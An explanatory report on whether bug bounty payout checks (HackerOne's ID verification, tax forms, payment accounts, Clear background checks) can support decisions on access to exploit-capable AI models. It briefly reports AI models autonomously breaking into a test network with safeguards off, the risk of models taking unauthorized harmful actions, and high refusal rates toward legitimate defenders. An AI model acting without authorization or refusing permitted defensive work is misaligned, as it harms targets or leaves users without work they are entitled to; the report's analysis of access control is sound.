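# Payout identity and tax checks on bug bounty platforms as evidence for access to AI hacking tools

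## What a payout identity check is, and what an access decision needs to know

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its systems. Organizations post these offers on platforms run by companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and independent researchers, also called hunters or hackers, take them up. Before paying a researcher, the platform carries out a payout check, in which it collects a tax form, has an outside company check a government identity document, and asks for an account to send the money to. The newest AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks on them, so their developers must decide who may use those abilities without the usual restrictions. Bug bounty researchers are obvious applicants, and many have already had an identity document checked. Whether that check should count toward access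 depends on what it established.

### From report to payment

Every program starts with a scope, which lists the websites, apps or devices that researchers may test and the rules for testing them. HackerOne's *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?* gives the examples of excluding certain domains and forbidding tests that interrupt the organization's business. It also distinguishes public programs, open to any eligible researcher, from private, invitation-only ones. Most programs pay more for more severe flaws.

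A researcher might discover, for example, that a shop's website lets one customer read another customer's orders. The researcher submits a report with numbered steps for reproducing the flaw and a proof of concept, which is a small working demonstration of the attack. According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, analysts from HackerOne or the shop then check that the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is in scope, which takes about two to four business days. The shop's own team confirms the impact, which takes roughly another four to ten days, and decides on the bounty. Payment typically comes about two weeks after submission, though HackerOne labels these times as placeholders and warns that programs vary. The researcher is paid only if others can reproduce the flaw, nobody had reported it before and the researcher followed the rules.

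Many bug reports never lead to a payout. Submissions to HackerOne reached a record in March 2026, up 76% in a year, and the company confirmed only about a quarter of findings as exploitable.

Nobody strictly needs to know who the researcher is until a payment is due. The shop can fix its website whether the report came from a professor or from someone using a pseudonym. Many organizations also run a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which takes in reports without promising payment, and HackerOne's *ID Verification* confirms that researchers may use these programs without showing any ID. Once the shop owes a researcher $2,000, however, someone has to establish who that person is, because a company must account for the payment, a tax authority may claim a share of it, and a bank has to accept it.

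HackerOne used to let researchers verify their identity only after they had submitted a valid report or received a reward. HackerOne and Bugcrowd now require ID before a researcher may submit to most paid programs, but HackerOne treats this as separate from the older requirement at payment, which it attributes to financial and regulatory obligations, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*.

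### The three parts, and whom each one serves

HackerOne's *Tax Forms* lists the usual requirements for a monetary award: a completed tax form, an approved identity check and a payment method. These requirements serve different institutions and are not a single test of the researcher, even though they are imposed together.

The tax form is for the tax authority. On it, the researcher states whether they are a US person and whether they are signing as an individual or a business, gives some personal details, and certifies that all this is correct. The form is not specific to hacking. Tidelift, which pays software maintainers, requires the same paperwork for the same reason. Its *US tax document guide for Lifters* says that a US company paying people for work must collect taxpayer information. Epic Games' *Can I join the Fortnite Developer Program without providing my tax information?*, which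 applies to people who design levels for a video game, adds that the company has to distinguish US residents from everyone else.

The identity check mainly serves the platform. Identity verification on these platforms means matching a live person to a government identity document, usually through photographs taken on a phone or webcam. The platform normally hands this to an outside vendor such as Veriff, Jumio or Persona. The vendor may add a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is seeing a person who is present rather than a picture, a mask or a fed-in video. The platform wants to pay the right person, keep one person from running several profiles, and enforce its bans. It also needs a reliable name for sanctions screening, in which it compares names and countries with government lists of people and places that it may not pay or serve. This screening serves both the government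 and the platform, since the platform bears the penalty for paying the wrong party.

Banks must perform know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who their customers are. US banks do so under a rule called the Customer Identification Program, which *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) lists among the situations in which an online service has to tie online activity to a known person. When a bounty goes to a bank account, then, a second institution should already have identified the account holder, for its own purposes and by its own methods. The platform gets some benefit from this without seeing the bank's file. It loses that benefit when no bank is involved, as can happen on HackerOne, which also sends bounties to any wallet that can receive Bitcoin or the dollar-linked token USDC. A person can set up such a wallet alone.

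A background check, which searches criminal and sometimes employment records, is separate from all three. HackerOne runs one for a select tier of researchers but does not require it for payment.

### Identity proofing: three steps and three levels

NIST SP 800-63A-4 (Temoshok et al.) is the current US standard for establishing who somebody is online. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes these guidelines for federal agencies. Private companies may adopt them, but bounty platforms don't have to follow them. The guidelines still provide the best vocabulary available, mainly because they separate things that a selfie app combines.

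In this vocabulary, identity proofing is the process of connecting the user of an online service to a real person with a stated degree of confidence. It has three steps.

1. Resolution settles which person the applicant claims to be. The provider collects documents and details until they single out one individual in the population it serves. "Maria Garcia" will not do. Maria Garcia with a date of birth and a passport number will.
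2. Validation settles whether the evidence is good. The provider examines the document for signs of forgery or alteration and compares the details with the records of whoever issued it, or with a source that draws on those records. For a US driver's license the issuer is a state motor vehicle department.
3. Verification settles whether the applicant is the person to whom the government issued the document. The provider can compare the applicant's face with the portrait, mail a code to the address on record, or make a tiny deposit in the applicant's bank account and ask for the amount. It may not rely on quiz questions about the applicant's past, which Temoshok and colleagues rule out for this step.

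Each step can fail while the others succeed. A thief with a stolen passport has valid evidence but fails verification. If a forger puts their own photograph in a fake passport, the face matches, and only validation can catch the fraud. Platforms use "verification" for the whole procedure, while NIST uses it only for the last step.

The confidence that the three steps provide depends on how rigorously the provider carries them out, which NIST grades in identity assurance levels. Level 1 gives some assurance that the claimed person exists and that the applicant is that person. One decent piece of evidence is enough, and face matching is optional. This level is meant to stop mass sign-ups by bots, invented identities, and attackers who have only someone's leaked personal data. At level 2, the provider collects more or better evidence and, when it works remotely, confirms that the applicant owns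 every piece of it. This should also stop basic forgeries, stolen documents and simple cons. The process can still run unattended over the internet. Level 3 requires the applicant to go to a site and deal directly with a trained agent, either in person or through a video kiosk that the provider controls. The provider also keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image. This level is meant to stop skilled and determined impostors.

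NIST sorts identity evidence into fair, strong and superior. An account at a bank that has checked its customer's identity can be fair evidence. Strong evidence must also carry a portrait or another biometric, and its issuer must be subject to regular public oversight. Superior evidence must also carry data with the issuer's digital signature, which a machine can check, as on the chip of a modern passport. If the provider never reads the signed data, the passport counts only as strong evidence.

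An applicant who only photographs a passport's picture page and takes a selfie supplies at most one piece of strong evidence, which meets the evidence rule for level 1. For level 2, the provider would need a second piece or the signed data from the passport's chip, and better face matching can't replace either. A bank account could be the second piece if somebody validates it and confirms that the applicant controls it, for instance with a tiny deposit. A payout check could therefore provide more evidence than the passport photo and selfie alone, depending on what the platform and its vendor actually check.

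An organization may use identity proofing to help decide whether a person is suitable for a service, but Temoshok and colleagues explicitly leave that decision outside their guidelines.

### Why AI developers restrict exploit-capable models

An exploit is a working attack on a software flaw, and an exploit-capable model is an AI model that can both find flaws and write exploits for them. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how capable such models have become. It used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,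 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An ordinary customer would not get these results, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the test setup contained a misconfiguration, but they do indicate what the safeguards prevent.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for the safeguards it describes. Malicious users might use the model to attack well-defended systems, and the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorized. Checking the user's identity is relevant only to the first danger.

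Malicious users are hard to block because defenders make the same requests. As of September 2026, the public version of Astra would review code and write patches but would refuse to produce proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Bounty programs want a proof of concept attached to a report. OpenAI concedes that its checks can slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. If a request for an exploit doesn't show whether it comes from a researcher or an attacker, the developer has to look at who is making it. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore set up trusted access programs, which relax the cyber safeguards for users they approve.

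### Six questions for an access decision

A developer deciding on such an approval wants to know more than the applicant's name. The decision involves six questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

1. Is there one real person behind the account? It might belong to a script, or it might be the fifth account of somebody whom the developer has already banned. Platforms have the same worry: Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* cites floods of poor reports from newly created or rotating accounts. Suspending a user achieves little if the user can return the next morning as someone else.

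2. Which person? A service could in principle establish that an account holder is human and has only one account without learning who it is. A name adds accountability, because there is then somebody to question, sue or prosecute. Temoshok and colleagues count accountability for high-risk actions among the reasons to identify people at all, and their example is a change in how fast a dam releases water.

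3. Is that person legally barred? This is the business of sanctions screening, and it can only be as good as the answer to question 2, since a false name will match no list. The question is also narrow. Plenty of people with convictions for computer crime appear on no sanctions list, and finding them takes a background check.

4. Is that person still the one using the account? Proofing happens on a particular afternoon, while the account may stay in use for years. NIST treats authentication, the routine evidence at each login that the same user has come back, as a process separate from proofing. Passwords get stolen, and people lend or sell accounts. Someone may even pass the identity check on another's behalf, in which case the wrong person has the account from the first minute.

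5. Can they do security work? A passport contains no information on this, but a record of accepted reports does. GitHub (2026) now sets a threshold for researchers in its bounty program and lets newcomers who fall below it make up to four initial submissions to show what they can do. For an AI developer, skill makes it more believable that an applicant has defensive work to do. It is also what one would expect of a competent attacker.

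6. Will they use the tool only on systems they may test? The same exploit can be welcome against an app within a program's scope and a crime against the server next door. The question concerns future conduct, so no document can settle it in advance. A developer can look at how the applicant has behaved under other programs' rules, ask which systems the applicant has permission to test, and watch what the applicant does with the model afterwards.

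## HackerOne: tax form, ID and payment method under one name

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the shop's website is Ana Duarte, a web developer in Lisbon who hunts for bugs in the evenings as "tidepool", and the shop runs its bounty program on HackerOne. By the time she receives the $2,000, HackerOne will have her legal name, home address, nationality and a picture of her passport, though the shop may still know her only as tidepool. In 2026, HackerOne changed the order in which it collects these details, so what an account shows about its owner depends partly on when the owner was active.

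### From username to first payment

When Ana opens an account, HackerOne learns little more than her email address. According to its sign-up guide for new members, the company asks for a username, a password of at least 12 characters and a click on a confirmation email. The username can be almost anything that isn't offensive, though HackerOne reserves the prefix "h1" for its staff. The terms that took effect on May 11, 2026 still let a member register under a pseudonym (HackerOne, 2026).

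The shop pays bounties, so Ana must pass the ID check before she can report the flaw. From her profile page, she signs HackerOne's Rules of Engagement, consents to Veriff processing her data, and follows a link to Veriff's site. The session closes after about five minutes, so she needs her document within reach. HackerOne says a passport, identity card, residence permit or driver's license will usually work, depending on the country. The document must be the physical original, undamaged and still valid. Ana photographs the picture page of her passport (with a card, she would photograph both sides). Veriff must be able to read the machine-readable zone, the lines of coded characters at the foot of the page, and a blurred or cropped zone is grounds for rejection. The instructions include nothing about the passport's chip, so in NIST's terms Ana is offering one piece of strong evidence.

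Ana may then have to take a selfie. In its instructions to researchers, HackerOne says this step applies "if requested", with the researcher and the document in the frame together. Ana has to face the screen and turn her head only when told to. HackerOne tells its customers, however, that every researcher photographs the ID and then themselves in real time for comparison. Without a selfie, the session would show only that somebody had Ana's passport in front of a camera. The 2026 terms list an image of the researcher among the things HackerOne needs before it can send a reward, so researchers probably do have to take a selfie normally.

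HackerOne also doesn't allow Ana to use a VPN, a proxy, Apple's iCloud Private Relay, a private browsing window or an extension that blocks scripts. She must use a real phone or computer, not an emulator (software that imitates one), and the phone can't be jailbroken (have the manufacturer's restrictions removed by its owner). These rules are probably meant to stop people from hiding their location or feeding prepared images to the camera. But security researchers use many of these tools every day, and an honest researcher can easily fail the first attempt by forgetting to switch something off. HackerOne then sends a new link. After two failures in a row, the researcher has to ask support for another.

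When the session ends, Veriff confirms only that it has collected the data. HackerOne makes the decision and emails it, usually within 72 hours. A later manual review can reverse an approval, for example because a reviewer notices that the researcher used a VPN. HackerOne may also ask anyone to verify again at any point in the year.

Ana passes the ID check and submits her report, and the shop awards her the $2,000. HackerOne's *Payment Preferences* requires an ID check, a payment method and a tax form, in that order, so she next chooses how to receive the money.

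| Payment method | What Ana enters | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Account holder's name, address, date of birth and account details | $50 for a local transfer, $100 through the international SWIFT network |
| PayPal | The email address of a PayPal account | None |
| Bitcoin or USDC | A wallet address | $15 |

She then completes the tax form and signs it by typing her name. HackerOne aims to review a new form within 72 business hours. The review may take longer if the details are incomplete or differ from those on an earlier form.

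HackerOne typically sends the money within ten business days of receiving both Ana's information and the shop's payment. If she refuses to provide her information, HackerOne may give her reward to a charity it chooses. It reviews any reward that has gone unpaid for nine months, and the money can go back to the shop.

### One person behind three checks

HackerOne requires Ana to complete the ID check in the name of the tax form holder, because these steps would establish much less if she could have a different person complete each one. Once she has submitted a tax form, she can't change its holder, and the names on her later forms and ID checks have to match the original. She may not transfer the profile to anyone else or have her rewards sent to a third party.

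These rules make an established account hard to sell. A buyer would get Ana's username and record but could not collect bounties in the buyer's own name, and would need Ana to show her passport and face again every year. HackerOne's terms also prohibit selling, leasing or sharing an account, and they limit each member to one. If Ana opened a second account, HackerOne would not verify it, because it verifies only one profile per person. Anyone who submits altered documents or has another person or a service complete the check faces a permanent ban.

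HackerOne can most reliably link the tax form to the ID, because it receives a name from both and can compare them. The payment account is harder to link to the researcher. HackerOne requires a bank account to be in the researcher's own name or a registered business name, and says that the name should match the tax form. It prohibits third-party accounts, monitors for them and may suspend researchers who use them. But Ana enters an account holder's name only on the bank transfer form. For PayPal she gives an email address, though PayPal has its own records of who the customer is. A Bitcoin address carries no name, so HackerOne would need other evidence to discover that the wallet belonged to Ana's cousin. HackerOne's older sign-up guide offered Bitcoin through Coinbase, an exchange that identifies its customers, but direct payment to a wallet involves no such institution.

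The platform also can't control what happens to the money after it is paid. Ana could give half of it to a friend who did the work. On programs that allow it, HackerOne lets the reporter share a bounty officially by adding up to ten collaborators and setting each person's portion. Each collaborator then needs a tax form, an ID check and a payment method to receive money. But this identifies a contributor only if the reporter lists them.

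A researcher may sign the tax form as a business, but HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* still treats someone who sets up a company merely to receive their own rewards as an individual. A firm that itself does security research gets a business account instead. Under HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, the account owner must be able to legally represent the firm and must repeat the ID check every 12 months. The owner is responsible for everything that authorized users do through the account, and must make sure that each of them complies with sanctions and export rules.

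A whole team can therefore use an account for which only one person has been verified. HackerOne may ask for further checks, but it leaves the owner to control who uses the account. It labels the profile "Business", which matters to an outsider relying on the account because the person using it may be someone whose ID HackerOne has never seen. HackerOne has no separate registration for AI agents. It directs groups that operate under one shared identity and legal entity to a business account.

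The checks also expire on different schedules. Ana must renew her ID verification every 12 months, or at least a month before her passport expires if that comes sooner. If she misses the deadline, she can't submit to bounty programs until she verifies again. Her tax form lasts three years. She is supposed to update it whenever her details change, but if she moves from Lisbon to Berlin and forgets, HackerOne could have a recently checked passport and a long-outdated address on file.

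### From getting paid to being allowed to submit

HackerOne used to ask for less. Jobert Abma, a co-founder, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the company collected tax information because it could not pay people without it, and ran background checks for customers that required them. HackerOne gave a similar account in written answers to the US Senate Commerce Committee. In programs with additional vetting, researchers might have to prove their identity, tax number or home address, or undergo a criminal record search, depending on what the customer wanted.

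HackerOne later made the ID check a condition of payment. An earlier version of its *Payment Preferences* already listed this condition, but also included a separate warning that Bitcoin and USDC wallets required ID. That warning would have been redundant if every payment required ID, so it seems to be left over from when HackerOne required ID only from people who wanted to be paid in cryptocurrency.

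Because of this history, an old payment doesn't prove that HackerOne checked the hunter's ID. Someone who earned $50,000 some years ago may have given HackerOne only a tax form, whereas a hunter with a currently verified profile has shown an identity document within the past 12 months.

Abma also told the committee that he was not much worried about bad actors, because most of the systems in question face the public internet, where anyone can already attack them. He said that people who want to help greatly outnumber those who want to do harm, and that if one person finds a flaw and keeps quiet, others will find it and report it. This is a reasonable argument for letting strangers into a public bounty program, because the invitation gives a would-be attacker little they didn't already have. It is much less reassuring about an exploit-capable model, because access may itself give an attacker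 a new ability.

The 2026 rule moved the ID check earlier again, from payment to submission. It applies to every bounty program on HackerOne, whatever settings the customer has chosen, but not to vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs). HackerOne's help pages describe the requirement as already in force and give no start date.

HackerOne introduced the rule mainly to deal with a flood of bad reports. Cyber Security News reported that the company wanted to reduce low-quality submissions, get valid reports through review faster, and keep researchers' reputations attached to their verified identities. None of these reasons concerns keeping criminals away from the platform. The outlet had originally attributed the rule to payment regulations, but corrected this after a clarification from HackerOne.

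Submissions to HackerOne did surge, reaching a record 46,947 in March 2026, according to company figures in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* The maintainers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15 and found that they could no longer cope. They responded by requiring a "signal" of at least 1.0 from anyone who wants to report a flaw. Signal is HackerOne's score for how reliably a researcher submits valid reports. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, programs that set such a threshold use the score for the past 365 days, and a researcher who falls short gets a small number of trial reports, shared across all the programs whose thresholds they miss.

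If people could open new accounts freely, they could get more trial reports after using up their allowance and escape a poor score. Holding each person to one verified profile makes both the allowance and the score count, and Bugcrowd has a similar rule for the same reason. The ID check should therefore help against people who keep starting over under new names, but it won't do much about those willing to send weak reports under their own. For them, a program still needs something like the signal threshold.

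The change mostly burdens beginners. Newcomers used to be able to find out whether they had any talent for this work before showing anyone an ID. Now they first have to give an outside company images of their passport, though many of them will never earn a bounty. Anyone who objects can still report through a VDP, usually for no money. HackerOne also gives verified researchers some privacy by providing an email alias that hides their real address from programs. That keeps Ana's details from the shop, but she still has to trust HackerOne and Veriff with them.

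### Who can see the result

HackerOne handles verification itself. The shop's security team can't see Ana's verification status, and can't review, speed up or waive her check. This seems slightly at odds with the green badge that HackerOne puts on the profile page of every ID-verified researcher. "Status" probably refers to the progress of an application, such as whether it is pending or why it failed, while the badge shows only a successful result. The shop hardly needs to look at either, because under the current rule HackerOne has verified the account behind any report that reaches the shop's bounty program.

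The badge shows that HackerOne has accepted an identity document for this profile and that the approval is current. It doesn't show Ana's name, her country, which document she used, or whether Veriff asked for a selfie. An AI developer looking at tidepool's page would learn that HackerOne knows who tidepool is. If Ana applied to that developer for access to a model, she would still have to show that the tidepool account was hers.

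Some customers do get researchers' names, because HackerOne lets certain programs require researchers to sign a custom agreement before joining. The program can then download a list of everyone who has signed, with each person's full name, username and country, and optionally their address. If Ana joins a bank's private program that requires such an agreement, the bank could learn her name even though the shop knows only her pseudonym.

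### Who cannot pass

Veriff supports only certain documents from certain countries. A researcher whose document is not on its list cannot be verified, and HackerOne makes no exceptions and does not review documents manually. The researcher can only wait for Veriff to extend the list or get a different document. Since the 2026 rule, this prevents them from submitting to bounty programs as well as getting paid. A researcher with a genuine but unsupported document is therefore shut out in the same way as someone Veriff has caught using a forgery, except that the researcher is not banned.

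The standard check is also closed to anyone under 18. HackerOne tells younger researchers to ask its support team about alternatives but doesn't describe them. Its terms allow minors on the platform if they disclose their age in writing and a parent or guardian agrees on their behalf, although HackerOne says the service is not intended for children under 13. A 16-year-old may therefore have a legitimate account and real findings without having passed the standard check.

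Other people pass the ID check but have trouble getting paid. HackerOne will not make transfers to banks on the US sanctions list, and it names Russia's VTB and Sberbank as examples. It also can't currently pay into accounts at HDFC Bank in India because of a problem between its banking providers and HDFC, but researchers can choose another payment method. A failed payout can therefore result from a legal restriction on the bank or an ordinary technical dispute, neither of which shows that the researcher did anything wrong.

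An AI developer that relied on the green badge alone would exclude everyone who can't get one. A missing badge is weak evidence against an applicant, who might have an unsupported document, be 17, have forgotten to renew, or never have used HackerOne.

### HackerOne Clear

HackerOne sells customers with sensitive systems an add-on called Clear, which gives them access to researchers who have passed a criminal background check. Researchers in Clear get a blue badge instead of the green one. For programs that need it, HackerOne can also confirm a researcher's residency or citizenship through additional ID checks that accept only certain documents.

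Ana can't join Clear yet. HackerOne contacts researchers who meet its criteria, which include at least $15,000 in lifetime bounties, and she is $13,000 short. She would also need an impact score of at least 15 and a minimum lifetime signal. The current ID verification page and a HackerOne data sheet give that minimum as 44, but HackerOne's older *Background Checks* gives 4. The lower figure is more believable, since Node.js considers a signal of 1.0 enough to show a record of valid reports, and 44 may be a typing error that somebody copied. Under HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, members whose activity or scores fall too low may lose their place in Clear programs.

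A company called Checkr runs the criminal check, which covers the past seven years. For a researcher in the United States, it uses the Social Security number to trace past addresses and aliases, then searches federal, state and local criminal records, although the state search covers only 46 states and Puerto Rico. It also checks the national sex offender registry and the watchlist of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions. The check takes four or five days on average in the United States and 12 to 16 in the Netherlands, and HackerOne has it repeated regularly.

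HackerOne's description of the ordinary ID check mentions nothing like the watchlist search. Its terms bar anybody whose use of the platform would violate US, UK or EU sanctions, and it may well screen names at some other point before paying. But a green badge alone doesn't establish that anyone has compared Ana's name with a sanctions list. For a US researcher with a blue badge, HackerOne says Checkr has made that comparison.

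Clear gives an AI developer evidence that a passport doesn't. The earnings and signal thresholds show that a member can do security work and has done it within other organizations' rules. The background check can turn up a conviction for computer crime, but it covers only seven years and can't find an offense that nobody prosecuted.

Clear's checks also vary by country. Outside the United States, Checkr performs the fullest search that local law permits, so two researchers with the same blue badge may have undergone quite different checks. HackerOne says that the law doesn't allow such checks in more than a dozen places, including Israel, Hong Kong and Iran, so researchers there can't earn the badge.

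## Tax forms and payment accounts: what the law requires to be checked

HackerOne wrote its own rules for the passport, the selfie and the badges, but US tax law governs the tax form, and the banks that receive its payments have their own identity rules. These legally required parts are less rigorous than they might seem. US tax law lets a payer accept most of what a researcher writes on the form without checking it, and the strict identity duties belong to the researcher's bank, which doesn't share its file with the platform.

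### The two forms

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has separate forms for US persons and everyone else. US persons, who include citizens living abroad and foreigners resident in the United States, complete a W-9. Other individuals, such as Ana in Lisbon, normally complete a W-8BEN. The researcher gives either form to the payer, who keeps it and doesn't send it to the IRS.

On a W-9, the researcher enters a name, an address, a tax classification such as individual or corporation, and a taxpayer identification number, which for most people is their Social Security number. There is no space for a date of birth, and nobody has to attach a document. Under the IRS's *Instructions for the Requester of Form W-9* (2024), the signer certifies four things under penalty of perjury:

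- The taxpayer number is correct.
- The signer is a US person.
- The signer has not become subject to backup withholding, a flat 24% deduction for tax, by failing to report interest or dividends.
- Any code claiming exemption from foreign-account reporting is correct.

The law doesn't always require a payee to sign Form W-9. Dinesen (2025), in *Form W-9 Compliance Procedures and Best Practices*, explains that a payee must sign for interest, dividends and broker proceeds, or after a first notice that their taxpayer identification number is wrong, but not for contract labor. A bounty looks much more like contract labor than like a dividend, so a platform could probably accept an unsigned W-9, though HackerOne has everyone certify and sign.

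The W-8BEN has lines for a name, country of citizenship, permanent address, US or foreign taxpayer number, date of birth and any claim under a tax treaty. The taxpayer number and birth date would help identify someone, but many researchers can leave them out. The IRS's *Instructions for Form W-8BEN* (2021) require a birth date from people documenting an account at a US office of a financial institution. Those account holders may also need to give a foreign taxpayer number, and people claiming treaty benefits generally need either a US or a foreign one. Ana has no such account with HackerOne and claims no treaty benefit, so the IRS apparently doesn't require either detail from her, though a platform may.

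Ana also signs under penalty of perjury. She declares that the form is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of her knowledge (IRS, 2026), and that she is the beneficial owner of the money or may sign for that person. The beneficial owner is generally the person who must count the payment as their own income. Someone who collects a bounty as a front for another hacker is only a nominee, and would be making a false statement by signing as the owner. The four W-9 certifications include no declaration quite like this one. Having it in writing is useful, but the threat of a US perjury charge probably worries a stranger abroad much less than it would a researcher in Texas.

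### What the payer has to check on a W-9

The payer must have a taxpayer number for the payee that isn't obviously incorrect when it sends the money. According to the IRS's *Backup withholding “B” program*, a number is obviously incorrect if it has more or fewer than nine digits or contains a letter, so an invented nine-digit number passes. If the number is missing or obviously incorrect, the payer must withhold 24% of a reportable payment and send it to the IRS. If it doesn't, it may owe the tax itself.

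The IRS usually compares the researcher's name and number with its own records only after the end of the year, when the payer files an information return reporting what it paid, normally Form 1099-NEC for independent work. If the name and number don't match those records, the IRS notifies the payer, which sends the researcher a notice and a new W-9 to complete. The researcher has to provide a document, a copy of their Social Security card, only after a second mismatch within three years.

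Many researchers earn too little from a platform for it to have to report them to the IRS. For payments made in 2026, a payer has to report only people it pays $2,000 or more in the year. The threshold was $600 until the end of 2025, and the IRS's *Backup Withholding Due to Missing Payee TIN*, from August 2025, still gives the old figure. Groom Law Group's *Form 1099-MISC Reporting Threshold Gets a Big Lift* (2025) adds that Congress raised the threshold for backup withholding to the same level. A US researcher who earns $1,900 from a platform in 2026 could therefore enter an invented taxpayer ID number, and the IRS might never see it.

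The threshold is higher still for third-party settlement organizations, which settle payments between buyers and sellers on a network. They report a payee only above both $20,000 and 200 transactions, according to the IRS (2025). If bounties were paid through such an organization, even a fairly successful hunter could go unreported.

A payer can check sooner through a free IRS matching service, which the IRS's 2013 guide, *Publication 2108A*, describes as completely voluntary. The payer submits pairs of names and taxpayer numbers, one at a time or in files of up to 100,000, and gets back a code for each. Code 0 means the name and number match, 2 means nobody currently has that number, and 3 means the name and number don't belong together. The IRS never supplies the right name, and it locks out a user for 96 hours after four attempts to pair one number with different names. Some of the codes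 refer to a "name control", which for an individual is normally the first four letters of the surname, so a match may not confirm the first name.

A platform has a good reason to use this service, since a successful match generally protects it from penalties if the IRS later objects to the number. HackerOne tells researchers only that it reviews each form for completeness, so it is unclear whether HackerOne uses the service.

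Even a match shows only that a name and taxpayer identification number belong together, so someone who has stolen both will pass. The IRS requires a payer that collects W-9s electronically to make "reasonably certain" that the person submitting the form is the one named on it. This is the closest the W-9 rules come to identity verification, but the IRS doesn't require a photograph or an identity document. HackerOne's ID check goes well beyond what many payers do to meet this standard.

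### Reason to know

The IRS has no matching service for foreign taxpayer numbers. A payer that receives a W-8BEN must instead review the form for completeness and consistency. Under the IRS's 2022 instructions for payers who request W-8 forms, the payer may then rely on the form unless it knows, or has reason to know, that something on it is unreliable or incorrect. A payer has reason to know if the form omits relevant information or contradicts itself, if the payer's own records contradict the form, or if the payer knows of facts that would make a reasonably prudent person doubt the form. In any of these cases, the payer must get a new form or other documents.

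This rule connects the tax form to the ID check, because a payer can't ignore evidence it already has that contradicts the form, though it doesn't have to look for any. Suppose a researcher shows HackerOne a US passport and then claims to be foreign on a W-8BEN. US citizens must use a W-9 wherever they live, so HackerOne can't rely on the W-8BEN. A platform that had never seen the passport could have accepted the W-8BEN in good faith.

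The name on a researcher's tax form may not exactly match the name on their passport. Bugcrowd's *Uploading Your Tax Form* warns researchers that accents and other international characters cause errors, because the IRS can't accept them in electronic filings. A researcher called João has to write Joao on the form, and anyone comparing it with his passport has to allow for the difference.

A W-8BEN generally expires at the end of the third calendar year after the year of signing. Ana would have to notify the payer within 30 days if she moved to the United States. But if she moved from Lisbon to Berlin, the form would remain valid unless she had used it to claim treaty benefits as a resident of Portugal. HackerOne asks researchers to update their forms when any information changes, which is stricter than the IRS rule.

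### Limits on using tax details for anything else

An AI developer can't easily use the tax system to check that an applicant's name and Social Security number match government records. The IRS's *Taxpayer Identification Number (TIN) Matching* limits the matching service to payers that submit information returns and their agents, and those payers may check only people to whom they make, or are likely to make, reportable payments. An AI developer's users normally pay the developer, so it can't use the service to vet them.

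HackerOne also could not simply pass its own result along. *Confidentiality of information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars anyone from using information obtained under the backup withholding law except to comply with that law or for purposes that tax-disclosure law permits. Violations can lead to civil damages. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids a payer to consider matching results when deciding whether to open or close a payee's account, so a payer may not ban someone because of a failed match. It may, however, turn away someone who refuses to give a number.

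These restrictions are tied to backup withholding, so they apply most clearly to W-9 details and matching results. They don't cover the passport images that HackerOne collects through Veriff for its separate ID check.

### $5,000 to Texas and $5,000 to India

In this example, HackerOne pays two hunters $5,000 each in 2026 for work they did at home. Cole Whitaker lives in Austin, Texas, and submits a W-9. Meera Pillai lives in Kochi, India, and submits a W-8BEN with no treaty claim. The table shows what happens to their details under US tax rules and does not cover HackerOne's ID check.

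| Detail | Cole in Texas | Meera in India |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The IRS compares it with his number after HackerOne files its return | Her word |
| Taxpayer number | The IRS compares it with his name | She can probably leave it blank, and nobody checks an Indian number |
| US or foreign status | His word | Her word |
| Country of citizenship | Not on the form | Her word |
| Address | His word | Her word |
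| Ownership of the money | No separate statement | Her word |

Cole receives the full $5,000. If he had left a digit out of his Social Security number, HackerOne would have had to withhold $1,200 and pay him $3,800. If he had invented all nine digits, he would probably have been paid in full, and the mismatch would have surfaced in 2027. If he had used a stolen name and number, the IRS would have found a match. The fraud might have gone unnoticed until the real owner learned of $5,000 in income they had never earned.

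Meera also receives the full $5,000, but HackerOne doesn't have to file a 1099 or otherwise report the payment to the IRS. Her form stays in HackerOne's records. She could have made up her address and Indian tax number, and no routine step in the US tax process would expose the lie unless something else in HackerOne's records contradicted her.

HackerOne's requirement that the tax form and ID carry the same name helps with both hunters because it compares what they wrote with a government document. This check uses the government's own records only if Veriff consults the authority that issued the document. Cole's name and number also go through a later IRS comparison. For Meera, the evidence depends almost entirely on how well Veriff examined her passport and face.

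### Why it matters where the work was done

The United States taxes foreigners at 30% on US-source pay for services, and the payer generally has to withhold the tax. The source of the pay is the place where the person does the work. If a bounty counts as pay for services and not as a prize, Meera's pay for work she does in Kochi is foreign-source income, even though the platform is American and the vulnerable website may be too.

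Now suppose Meera found the flaw while attending a hacker conference in Las Vegas. HackerOne would have to withhold $1,500 unless a treaty exempted her. To claim an exemption for that work, she would need Form 8233 instead of a W-8BEN, and a US taxpayer number. Because the payer sends Form 8233 to the IRS, a week's work in Las Vegas could bring her to the agency's attention in a way that years of bug hunting from Kochi would not.

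Where a hunter works also affects how much reason a payer has to check the tax form. If the payer wrongly fails to withhold, the IRS can charge it the 30% tax plus interest and penalties. When a foreign hunter works outside the US, there is no US tax to withhold, so the payer has little financial reason to question the form.

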